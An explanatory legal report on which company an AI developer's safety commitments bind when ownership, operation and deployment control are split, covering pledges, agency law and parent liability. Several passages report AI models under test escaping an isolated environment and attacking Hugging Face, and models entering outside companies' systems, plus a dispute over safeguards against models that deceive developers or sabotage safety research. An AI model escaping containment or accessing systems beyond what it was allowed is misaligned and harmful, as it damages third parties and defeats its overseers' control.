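# Which party an AI developer's safety commitments bind when ownership, operation and control are split

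## What a safety commitment is, and how owner, operator and controller come apart

A safety commitment is a statement in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer promises to do, or not do, something to reduce risk from its models. For example, a developer may promise to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, to protect the model from theft, or to delay a release until certain safeguards work. The bound party is the person or legal entity that is in breach if the promise is not kept.

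It is easy to tell which party a safety commitment binds when one company trains a model, owns it, runs it on its own computers and sells it under its own name. In much of the industry, these roles are divided among several companies. A developer may be partly owned by a second company, rent computers from a third and reach customers through a fourth, each with its own legal identity and contracts. If the model reaches the public without a safeguard the developer promised, it may be unclear which company, if any, has broken the commitment.

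### The forms a commitment takes

Many developers have published a safety framework, a document that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. They cover thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, security for the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which anyone with a copy can run), safeguards on use, and conditions for halting a release. A framework of this kind has no counterparty, meaning nobody has given the company anything in return for it. The company writes the framework itself, can rewrite it, and has reason to follow it mostly because of its reputation.

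In the United States, the law against deceptive statements gives companies a legal reason, besides reputation, to honor their public commitments. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws deceptive practices. Under the Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The Commission need not show that anyone was misled, and it presumes that express claims, and claims significantly involving safety, are material. The rule generally does not cover obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers would not take seriously. Because the wrong lies in misleading people, a company that openly drops a commitment before acting against it leaves consumers much less to be misled about.

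The second form of safety commitment is a pledge signed with others. In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, a group that later grew to 15, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that the FTC could treat a broken pledge as a deceptive statement, as it had done with companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. Most coverage, by contrast, treated the commitments as unenforceable. As far as the published record shows, no court has adopted the firm's argument for AI commitments. The firm also conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, which leaves the theory largely untested in court.

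In September 2026, executives of six companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to the ABC News report *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), which also covered an FTC investigation into alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged the developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's, but it is hard to dispute that the companies designed these commitments to be voluntary.

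An undertaking to a regulator is different because it has a counterparty. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to block the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records an agreement between the state and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the top of the group, "together with its subsidiaries". Delaware obtained its own undertakings, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across the two sets of documents. These undertakings bind much as a contract would, except that the other party is a public officer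 acting for the state's residents.

An ordinary contract can also contain a safety commitment. A developer that licenses a model to a customer may require the customer to keep a filter running, or a customer may require the developer to test the model first. Either side can then sue the other for damages or an order to perform. People outside the contract usually cannot sue, even if the safeguard would have protected them.

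The last form is a published framework that a statute makes enforceable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most heavily trained models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. Materially false or misleading statements about compliance attract the same penalty, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The legislature prescribed the framework's topics but left most of the substance to the company, which may change its commitments as long as it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of an agreement between a developer and a federal government entity.

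The same promise can take several of these forms at once. A company might promise filters in its framework, repeat the promise in a joint pledge and write it into its licences. If a filter is missing, the FTC, a state attorney general and a customer could each have a complaint, but on different grounds and perhaps against different companies.

### Owner, operator and controller of deployment

"Owner" can mean the owner of the company or the owner of the model. The company's owner holds its shares and, with enough of them, can choose its directors. The model's owner holds the legal rights in it, such as copyright, trade secrets or rights under a licence. A majority shareholder does not own the model just by holding shares, since a company's assets belong to the company. The operator runs the model on computers from day to day. The controller of deployment can decide who gets the model, with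 which safeguards, and whether to switch it off.

Control of deployment consists of several powers. Holding the weights comes first, because a copy is enough to run the model and a developer that has handed one over cannot be sure of getting it back. A second power is setting safeguards. Training builds some protections into the weights, but many filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and whoever administers them can loosen or remove them. A third is admitting users, which means issuing accounts, checking identities and refusing customers.

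Once the model is in use, the powers to see how it is used and to switch it off also matter. A company without access to the usage logs may not learn that a safeguard has failed or that a customer is misusing the model. Switching off can mean closing one account, suspending a service or deleting every copy of the weights, and an entity that can close an account may be unable to delete every copy.

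Different companies can hold these powers because companies specialise. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) charts relationships among about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents. Cloud companies supply the computing used to train and run models, model developers supply models to firms that build applications on them, and investors take ownership stakes. The map records ownership and control separately from supply, and many organisations appear in more than one role. A cloud company may train its own models while supplying computing to a rival developer, so a single data centre could run models under two different safety frameworks. Cen and colleagues caution that public documents omit private deals. This is a serious gap for this report, because parties often use private agreements to settle who keeps the logs or who may turn off a filter.

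*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain from the legal side. A developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it, a user obtains output from it, and a recipient experiences the result without having helped produce it. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for roughly what the paper calls the user.) The developer knows the model's weaknesses, which the user may not know, but does not know how others will use it. According to the paper, no single entity controls the whole chain, and a regulator that places every duty on one party makes that party answerable for things beyond its knowledge and control.

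### Parent, Lab, Host and Platform

Suppose Parent owns 60% of the shares in Lab. Lab trained a model, M, owns the rights in it, and publicly promised never to deploy it without a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Host, a cloud company, runs M's weights in its data centres. Platform sells access to M under a licence from Lab and can change M's safety settings through an administrator account. Lab supplied M with the filter on, but some months later Platform switched the filter off because customers doing legitimate biology had complained about refusals.

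| Power | Who has it in the example |
|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Lab and Host each have a copy |
| Setting safeguards | Platform, through the account that Lab gave it |
| Admitting users | Platform |
| Seeing usage | Platform; Host and Lab see only what their contracts allow |
| Switching off | Host can stop the computers, Platform can close its service, Lab can end the licence and demand that both stop |

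Parent does not appear in the table. It can replace Lab's directors, and new directors might instruct Lab to end the licence, but Parent has no direct access to M. Lab owns the model, Host operates it, and Platform has most of the day-to-day control over deployment.

Platform turned off the filter, but only Lab had made a promise about it. Whether Lab has broken that promise depends first on what "deploy" means. California's SB 53 defines it as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. If Lab's promise has that meaning and concerns only the moment of supply, Lab kept it, because M left Lab with the filter on. If the promise concerns the condition in which M remains available, Lab has been in breach since Platform turned off the filter, even if nobody at Lab knew.

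The second reading fits the word "never" better. It also fits the purpose of the promise, because a filter that any reseller can remove protects very little. An intermediate reading is that Lab promised to take reasonable steps to keep the filter in place. A court or regulator would then examine Lab's decision to hand over the administrator's account, and whether the licence required Platform to leave the filter on. On any of these readings, only Lab made the promise. Parent, Host and Platform are bound only if something else connects them to it.

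### Breach of a commitment and liability for harm

Suppose one of Platform's customers uses the unfiltered model to make a pathogen, and people fall ill. The party that broke the promise may not be the one that must compensate them. A party is in breach if its conduct doesn't match its words, even if no one is injured. Liability for harm depends on who caused the injury and whether that party owed the victims a duty to prevent it. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for agents and machines that go wrong is not absolute and depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took. Platform could be liable on that basis although it promised nothing, because the danger of removing such a filter is fairly obvious. Lab could be in breach but not liable if, for instance, the customer would have succeeded with the filter on.

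Under California's SB 53, the penalty for departing from a safety framework does not depend on harm, so an alleged breach can matter even when no one alleges an injury. In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had classed the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, and the watchdog read the framework as requiring protections at that level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the extra protections applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to act independently over long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It said it was confident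 that it complied with SB 53.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the attack fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53. The statute's definitions help explain why, since loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

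California's Attorney General still sued OpenAI. The complaint, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law because OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegations remain unproven, but SB 53 does not rule out claims of this kind, because its duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

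To find the bound party in the example, and in the real arrangements that resemble it, one has to answer four questions:

- Who promised? The statement may have come from Lab, from an executive speaking for Lab, or from Parent on behalf of a group.
- Which entities does that promisor include? A promise by "Lab and its affiliates" may or may not reach Parent, and company law limits how far an owner answers for the company it owns.
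- Did the duty pass to anyone else? Lab's contracts with Host and Platform may have passed it on, and so may a later sale of Lab or of M.
- Does a law impose the duty regardless of who promised? A statute may bind Lab because it trained M, or Platform because it supplies M to the public.

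## Who made the promise: names, signatures and the law of agency

A promise binds whoever made it, so identifying the bound party starts with the name on the document and the person who signed it. Since 2023 governments have brokered three joint pledges on AI safety, and all of them list companies by everyday names such as "Google" and "Meta". These names are often ambiguous. "Google" can mean a brand, the company Google LLC or, loosely, the whole group headed by Alphabet Inc., which owns Google LLC. A brand is not a legal person and so cannot break a promise, and the same is generally true of a corporate group. Each company in the group is a legal person and normally has to make its own promises.

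### The names in three pledges

OpenAI published the July 2023 White House commitments on its website. The text refers to "companies making this commitment" without naming them, so the names have to come from the announcement. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists four established technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three AI laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, most of whose staff moved to Microsoft the following year). The commitments do not mention subsidiaries, affiliates or later owners. The only hints about whether these are covered are a few possessives, as when the companies agree to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images from "their publicly available systems". If a subsidiary runs such a system, its parent could argue that the system is not its own, although few users would agree.

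Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The White House also changed the scope for the September group. In the July 2023 text, the commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. In the September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, they cover models more powerful than the best one produced by "the company making the commitment", so which models are covered depends on which company made the promise.

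Suppose a group has two subsidiaries, one with a leading model and one with much weaker models. If the whole group made the promise, the weaker subsidiary could release improved models for years without testing them under the pledge, since none would beat the group's best. If the weaker subsidiary made the promise alone, it would have to test every model that beat its own previous best. The pledge's wording allows both readings.

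The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are pledges by "organisations". The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 of them and no individual signatories (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Some names are more exact than others. "Samsung Electronics" is close to a registered company name and excludes the other Samsung businesses, but "Zhipu.ai" looks like a web address. The UK government's official page of the same title (2024) records that more organisations joined in February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai.

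The Seoul text does not mention subsidiaries either, but it defines an organisation's "home government" as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. A multinational group usually has one headquarters and subsidiaries registered in many countries, so the definition fits a whole enterprise better than a single subsidiary. This is only an inference, and a company could argue for a narrower reading on the grounds that a subsidiary may have a headquarters too.

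The White House accord of September 2026 differs from the earlier pledges because individuals signed it. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, President Trump signed alongside six executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Each company is to set up internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The quoted passages contain no reference to subsidiaries or affiliates.

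| Pledge | Names given | Term for the promisors | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | "Companies" | The text names no individual |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 organisations, later 20 | "Organisations" | The host governments announced the names |
| White House, 2026 | Six companies | "Each of our companies" | Six executives and President Trump |

The duty to set up a board committee hints at which entity the 2026 signatories had in mind. Independent directors usually sit on the board of a group's ultimate parent company, particularly if it is publicly traded. For Google, this suggests Alphabet. Pichai is chief executive of both companies, so he could have been signing for either under the name "Google".

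Another signatory's name changed within weeks. In December 2026 the White House met the companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. Its list of participants, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, had SpaceX where the accord had xAI. SpaceX had acquired xAI earlier in the year. A Brazilian report of the same meeting, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, has "SpaceXSI". The companies agreed at the meeting to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027. It makes a practical difference whether that committee belongs to the board of SpaceX, which also builds rockets and satellites, or to the board of a subsidiary that only develops AI.

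Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI, Amazon holds shares in Anthropic, and both companies rent computing to AI developers. On paper, therefore, the accord covers OpenAI and Anthropic but not Microsoft or Amazon.

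*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that only six companies signed the accord, although it is worded as though it covered everyone "training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but many more deploy them. The firm left open whether the deployers would adopt the accord. Under the law of agency, the six signatories cannot commit deployers that have not adopted it.

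### "We" in a safety framework

Developers usually write their safety frameworks in the first person plural, but "we", like a brand name, may not identify a particular legal entity. METR's list of published frameworks gives Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, as the issuer of Google's framework, but "Google" made the promise at Seoul to publish one. Google DeepMind grew partly out of a British company that Google bought in 2014, so "we" could mean a division of Google LLC, a British subsidiary or both. If it means a division, the promisor is Google LLC, because a division has no separate legal existence.

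OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similarly unclear about which entity is the "we" that promises to test a model, because "OpenAI" is the common name of a nonprofit and the companies beneath it. California's attorney general avoided this problem in the 2025 memorandum by naming OpenAI, Inc. "together with its subsidiaries". That phrase is only four words long, which suggests that the other documents are vague out of habit or choice, not because precise wording is hard to draft.

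In a dispute, the most sensible reading of "we" would probably depend on the audience. The FTC judges whether a statement is deceptive by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. Hardly any consumers distinguish between two companies called OpenAI, so a regulator could fairly treat "we" as including whichever of them supplies the product. A court asked to enforce a contract would look more closely at which entity had agreed to it.

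*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* treats each of the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments as one unit under its everyday name. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They initially agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. For indicators about a model, such as the protection of its weights, the team looked only at the company's flagship model.

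The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. It may, for instance, have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights.

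The choice of unit affects what these figures can show. Because only the flagship counted, a group could neglect a minor subsidiary's models without losing a point. Companies that make no audio or visual models automatically met the indicators on marking such content, which helped raise that commitment's average to 92.2%. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9%.

The paper also gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from the data-analysis firm Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the results table. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scores zero and 22.9% if it scores 100%.

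The researchers thought some commitments made little sense for some signatories, such as protecting model weights for companies that largely do not develop models. They recommended writing commitments for particular companies or for a particular layer of the supply chain. They cited the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse as an example to follow, because Meta and Microsoft have different duties under them that reflect the different platforms they run. Such a commitment may still leave the legal entity unnamed, but it identifies the activity, and it is usually possible to find out which entity carries out that activity.

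### Who can sign for a company

A company can make a promise only through people, and agency law determines when a person's words count as the company's. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised the American rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). The Restatement is not itself law, but American courts often follow it. Courts developed these rules mainly for contracts and injuries, and a voluntary pledge may involve neither. The rules still matter because a regulator who accuses a company of misleading the public must first show that the statement was the company's.

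In the Restatement's terms, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority to do something if the principal's words or conduct lead the agent reasonably to believe that the principal wants it done. The chief executive of an AI company would have actual authority to sign a pledge if the board resolved that she should, or if it had put her in charge of government relations in such broad terms that she could reasonably take signing to be part of her job. Actual authority depends only on the dealings between company and agent, so what the White House believed about her powers is irrelevant to it.

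Outsiders cannot see board resolutions, so the law protects them through apparent authority. This binds a company when something it did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent can act for it. Appointing someone to a senior position is often enough, at least for the acts that usually go with that position. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Even if the board had privately told Brockman not to sign, the White House could reasonably have assumed that a company president sent to such a meeting spoke for OpenAI. An engineer who turned up uninvited and claimed to speak for OpenAI could not have bound it, because OpenAI would have done nothing to support the claim.

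A company can also ratify an act, which means approving it afterwards, if someone acted or claimed to act on its behalf without authority. It can do so expressly or through conduct that makes sense only if it consents. The company is not bound if it ratified the act without knowing the important facts, and it cannot accept only the favourable part of a transaction. If these conditions are met, the law generally treats the act as though the agent had been authorised from the start.

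Ratification makes it hard for companies to disown the joint pledges. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it was making the White House commitments and published their text, along with an approving quotation from its vice-president of global affairs. After that, the company could hardly have argued that whoever agreed to them lacked the authority to do so.

SpaceX's position under the 2026 accord is less clear. A company can ratify only what someone did on its behalf, and Musk signed for xAI. If he was acting for xAI alone, SpaceX had nothing to ratify when it met the White House in December. Any commitment by SpaceX would then date from that meeting and consist of what it agreed to there. If everyone at the signing understood "xAI" to mean SpaceX's AI business, the September signature could have been SpaceX's from the beginning.

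An agent who signs for a named principal, with authority to do so, does not normally become a party to the agreement, because the other side knows whose promise it is getting and the agent has made no promise of their own. The accord's wording also suggests that the companies made the promise, since the executives wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If Meta fails to appoint an auditor, the company has departed from the accord but Zuckerberg personally has not, even though he also drafted it.

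Agents are themselves bound, however, if they agree to be, and usually also if they reveal that they are acting for someone but do not say whom, because the other side then has nobody else to rely on. An agent who claims authority without having it can be liable for the loss this causes. Executives who head several companies therefore have a practical reason to state in writing which company they are signing for. Musk, for example, also runs Tesla, which develops AI for its cars, and nothing in the name "xAI" suggests that he was committing Tesla.

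Under the same rules, a parent company's signature does not by itself bind its subsidiary. Authority comes from the principal, so the subsidiary must have authorised the parent, made it appear authorised, or accepted the promise later. Owning the subsidiary's shares does not give the parent this authority. A parent can often get the subsidiary to join by appointing directors who will agree to it. If the parent promised that its whole group would test every model, and the subsidiary did not do so before its directors agreed to join, the parent may have broken its promise but the subsidiary has not broken one. A subsidiary's signature also does not bind its parent unless the parent authorised it or made it appear authorised. Company law determines whether the parent is responsible for the subsidiary on some other ground.

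### When control makes a principal

Under the Restatement, agency arises when two people consent that one will act on the other's behalf and subject to the other's control. They do not need to sign anything, and a court can infer their consent from how they behave, whatever they call the relationship. Control alone is not enough, since a landlord can control what a tenant does with a flat without the tenant acting for the landlord. Acting for someone's benefit is not enough either if that person has no right to give instructions.

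*A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1981, shows how far liability through agency can extend. Warren Grain & Seed, which bought grain from local farmers, collapsed and left 86 of them unpaid. It had borrowed heavily from Cargill, a much larger grain company that also bought most of Warren's grain. The farmers argued that Warren had bought their grain as Cargill's agent, so Cargill had to pay.

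The court agreed and held Cargill liable. Cargill financed Warren's grain purchases and operating expenses, criticised its finances, constantly made recommendations, could enter its premises to inspect the books, and had to approve some major decisions, including dividend payments. The court accepted that many of these powers are common in ordinary lending, but it based its decision on all the circumstances together and gave weight to Cargill's purpose, which was to secure a supply of grain rather than to earn interest as a lender.

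Several AI developers have investors who also sell them computing or distribute their models. But the usual rights of an investor, such as a board seat or a veto over a merger, give far less control than Cargill had. For a court to find agency, the investor would need to be involved in running the developer, and the developer would need to be working on the investor's behalf. The farmers also had contracts and had delivered grain, whereas the public has usually given nothing in exchange for a safety pledge. Even if a court did find agency, the developer's promise would at most become the investor's promise as well, and it would be no more enforceable than before.

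### Tests run with a contractor

In 2026, models developed by Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' computer systems during tests. Some of these tests involved Irregular, a contractor that assesses the security of AI models. All three developers had signed at least the two White House pledges, but Irregular had signed none of the three pledges. If Irregular was acting as a developer's agent, its actions in running a test would generally count as the developer's own.

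The models were not agents in the legal sense, although the industry uses "agent" for software that carries out tasks by itself. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. During a test run with a contractor, that person could be the developer, the contractor or both.

The case for agency is strongest if Irregular worked under the developer's direction and the developer chose what to test, limited what the model could reach, watched the results as they came in and could stop the test at any moment. The case is weaker if Irregular designed the test environment with its own methods and only reported its findings, as a surveyor does for a house buyer. A contract calling Irregular an "independent contractor" would not settle the question, because some independent contractors are agents, and it would matter less than whether the developer had the right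 to give instructions during the test.

This creates some tension with the 2026 accord, under which companies are to bring in independent auditors or evaluators. The more independent an evaluator is, the less likely it is to be the developer's agent, and the harder it is to attribute its mistakes to the developer. The developer would be answerable for more if it closely supervised the evaluator, but the evaluator's findings would then be less useful to the public.

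Agency may matter less for deciding whether a commitment was broken than for deciding who is liable for the resulting losses. A developer that has promised to do something safely does not usually escape the promise by hiring someone else to do it. If its safety framework promised secure testing, the developer would be in breach when a contractor's test was insecure, whether or not the contractor was its agent. The contractor would have broken the framework only if it had undertaken to follow it. The companies whose systems the models entered have more reason to care about agency, since they might want to recover their losses from the developer because of something the contractor did.

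A separate difficulty is that the developers' early commitments said little about containing tests. In the 2023 White House text, companies commit to having outsiders probe their models for weaknesses and to keeping unreleased weights in a secure environment, but they do not promise to keep a model under test out of other people's systems. At Seoul they undertook to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training, but again made no specific promise about how to contain a test. The 2026 accord comes much closer, requiring companies to have controls to ensure that "their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as The Tribune quotes it. Because this duty covers "their models", it binds the developer regardless of who conducts the test. The accord does not apply to events before 29 September 2026, however, so for earlier tests one would have to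 look to each developer's own framework.

In the example of Parent, Lab, Host and Platform, suppose Lab's chief executive signed the promise about the biological weapons filter in Lab's name. Lab is bound because she had actual authority, or at least appeared to, but she is not bound personally. Parent is not bound merely because it owns 60% of the shares. It would be bound if it had also authorised her to promise on its behalf, or had led others to think so, for instance by announcing the promise as its own. If Parent's chief executive had signed instead, and only for Parent, Lab would not be bound unless it authorised or adopted the promise. Platform sells access to M on its own account and chooses its own settings, so it is probably not Lab's agent, and neither is Host if it only rents out computers. If Lab decided whom Platform served, dictated the settings and had Platform sell on its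 behalf, Platform could be Lab's agent, and its turning off the filter might count as Lab's own act.

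## When a parent company answers for its subsidiary

Owning a company does not make the owner a party to its promises. Under the rule lawyers call separate personality, each company has its own rights and duties, distinct from those of its owners. Raising Parent's stake in Lab from 60% to 100% would not make Parent any more bound by Lab's promise about the filter. A related rule, limited liability, means that if Lab collapses owing money, its shareholders lose what they invested, but its creditors cannot ordinarily ask them for more.

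The usual justification for both rules is that people are more willing to fund risky businesses when they know the most they can lose, but outsiders bear any losses beyond that limit. Bradshaw (2020), in *Corporate Liability for Toxic Torts Abroad*, points out that parent companies collect the profits of a subsidiary's risky activity but are generally insulated from its liabilities. An AI group could use the rules this way by placing its most dangerous models in a subsidiary with few assets and having only that subsidiary make safety commitments.

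Courts have developed several exceptions, mostly in cases about pollution, unpaid debts and fraud. No court appears to have applied any of them to an AI safety commitment. Most depend on how closely the parent was involved, so this section uses two versions of the example. In the hands-off version, Parent appoints a majority of Lab's directors and leaves them to run the company. In the hands-on version, Lab cannot release or license a model until a committee of Parent's employees approves the terms. That committee approved Platform's licence, including the administrator account that Platform later used to turn off the filter.

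### Veil piercing

A court pierces the corporate veil when it sets aside a company's separate legal personality and makes the owner answer for the company's obligations. The test varies between American states, but courts usually require that the owner dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no real existence of its own, and used that domination to commit fraud or a similar wrong. Many courts also require proof that the wrong caused the claimant's loss.

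Evidence of domination often includes a subsidiary with far too little money for its line of business, funds mixed with the parent's, and a board that never really met. Domination alone does not make the parent liable, so a parent can make every important decision for an honest, properly funded subsidiary and keep its protection from the subsidiary's liabilities. Misconduct by the subsidiary is also not enough if the subsidiary acted on its own initiative.

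English law is stricter about veil piercing. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court largely confined it to people who use a company they control to evade a legal obligation they already have. This rule could apply if Parent had signed a contract promising to keep a filter on M and then moved M to a new subsidiary to sell it without the filter. It would be much less likely to apply if Parent had only made a voluntary pledge, because there may be no legal obligation to evade.

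Courts pierce the corporate veil sparingly because the law deliberately offers investors limited liability. Setting up a subsidiary to contain a risk is a normal use of it, so a claimant has to show some further abuse. Norton Rose Fulbright's *United States* (2021), a guide to parent liability, describes the American threshold as high. The law professor Robert Thompson found 637 veil-piercing cases involving corporate groups, and courts pierced the veil in 237, or about 37%. That share is high for a remedy granted sparingly, but his count covers only disputes that led to a court decision, and many claimants with weak cases would have settled or never sued.

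The outcomes are also hard to predict. According to *Domination of a Subsidiary* (1999), critics regard many decisions as little more than a list of factors followed by a conclusion. A lawyer could tell Parent which facts would count against it, but not how many of them would make it liable.

In the hands-off version, a veil-piercing claim against Parent would almost certainly fail, since majority shareholders are expected to choose directors. It would probably fail in the hands-on version too. The committee's approvals are evidence of control, but Lab still has its own money, staff and board, and approving a licence is not fraud. The claim could succeed if Parent had left Lab with almost no money and had it promise a filter to win a customer, knowing that Lab would not keep the promise. Parent would then be liable for Lab's obligation as if it were its own, including damages for breach of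 contract. As with agency, a pledge that was unenforceable against Lab would also be unenforceable against Parent.

### Operating the facility

A parent can also be liable for what it did itself. The leading American case concerns a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. In 1965 CPC International set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the plant, which was already polluting the soil and water and continued to do so. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the next owner went bankrupt five years later. State officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste at the site. The subsidiary no longer existed when the federal government sued for clean-up costs in 1989, so the government pursued CPC.

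It relied on a 1980 statute, often called Superfund, that requires anyone who owned or operated a polluting facility when the waste was disposed of to pay for the cleanup. The trial judge held CPC liable as an operator, mainly because it had chosen the subsidiary's directors, filled senior posts with its own officials and taken part in major decisions. An appeals court reversed this ruling by seven votes to six. The majority thought that, without veil piercing, a parent could be an operator only if it ran the plant in place of the subsidiary or alongside it in a kind of joint venture.

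In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which uses CPC's later name, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected both approaches. The trial judge had looked at CPC's relationship with its subsidiary, but the statute was about CPC's relationship with the plant. Extensive control of a subsidiary may help justify piercing the veil, but a parent is directly liable as an operator only if it took part in running the facility. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) accordingly separates derivative liability, which holds the parent liable for the subsidiary's acts, from direct liability for the parent's own acts.

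The opinion, which FindLaw publishes in full, defines an operator as someone who manages, directs or conducts operations specifically related to pollution, including the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste and decisions about complying with environmental regulations. Someone can therefore be an operator without physically running the equipment. The equivalent for an AI model would include whoever decides which safeguards to apply, as well as the company that runs the model on its computers.

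A later federal appeals decision shows that influence over an industry is not enough to make a party an operator. The US government had directed production at a plant during wartime, and the company that later had to clean up the site argued that the government was therefore an operator. The court disagreed because the government had not controlled the plant's pollution-related activities.

A parent's executives often sit on a subsidiary's board, and courts presume that they "change hats", acting for the subsidiary when they do its business. If Sundar Pichai, who heads both Alphabet and Google, approved the release of a Google model, a court would start by assuming that he did so for Google. The presumption is strongest when the decision follows normal corporate practice, weakens as the decision departs from it, and is weakest when an officer does something that plainly harms the subsidiary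 but benefits the parent.

The presumption did not cover G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs. He had no position at the subsidiary, so whatever he did at the plant, he did for CPC. The trial judge had found that he became heavily involved in the subsidiary's environmental issues and issued directives on how to respond to regulators. A parent may monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. The justices said the critical issue was whether Williams's actions were, "in degree and detail", eccentric by the normal standards of parental oversight.

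The justices did not decide whether Williams had crossed that line. The lower courts had not focused on the point, the trial judge had given few details of what Williams did, and the parties disagreed about how involved he was. The justices therefore sent the case back for the lower courts to re-examine his role and that of any other CPC agent at the plant.

*Bestfoods* concerned a pollution statute, but its reasoning draws on the general rule that a company is responsible for wrongs its own agents commit. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on that reasoning in *Forsythe v. Clark USA, Inc.* (2007), a negligence case over a fatal refinery fire. The court held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a business and budget strategy through specific directions, went beyond an owner's normal control, and disregarded the subsidiary's interests. Under this rule, an AI parent that merely approved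 a lower annual budget for Lab would not be liable, but one that ordered Lab to cancel a particular set of safety tests would be much more likely to be.

In the hands-off version, Parent faces little risk of liability under *Bestfoods*, because a court would presume that Lab's directors were acting for Lab. The risk is greater in the hands-on version, because the committee's members work only for Parent, as Williams worked only for CPC, and they decide on safeguards release by release. If they had reviewed only the price of each licence, they would have been supervising Lab's finances, but approving an account that could turn off a biological weapons filter is much closer to running the activity that creates the danger.

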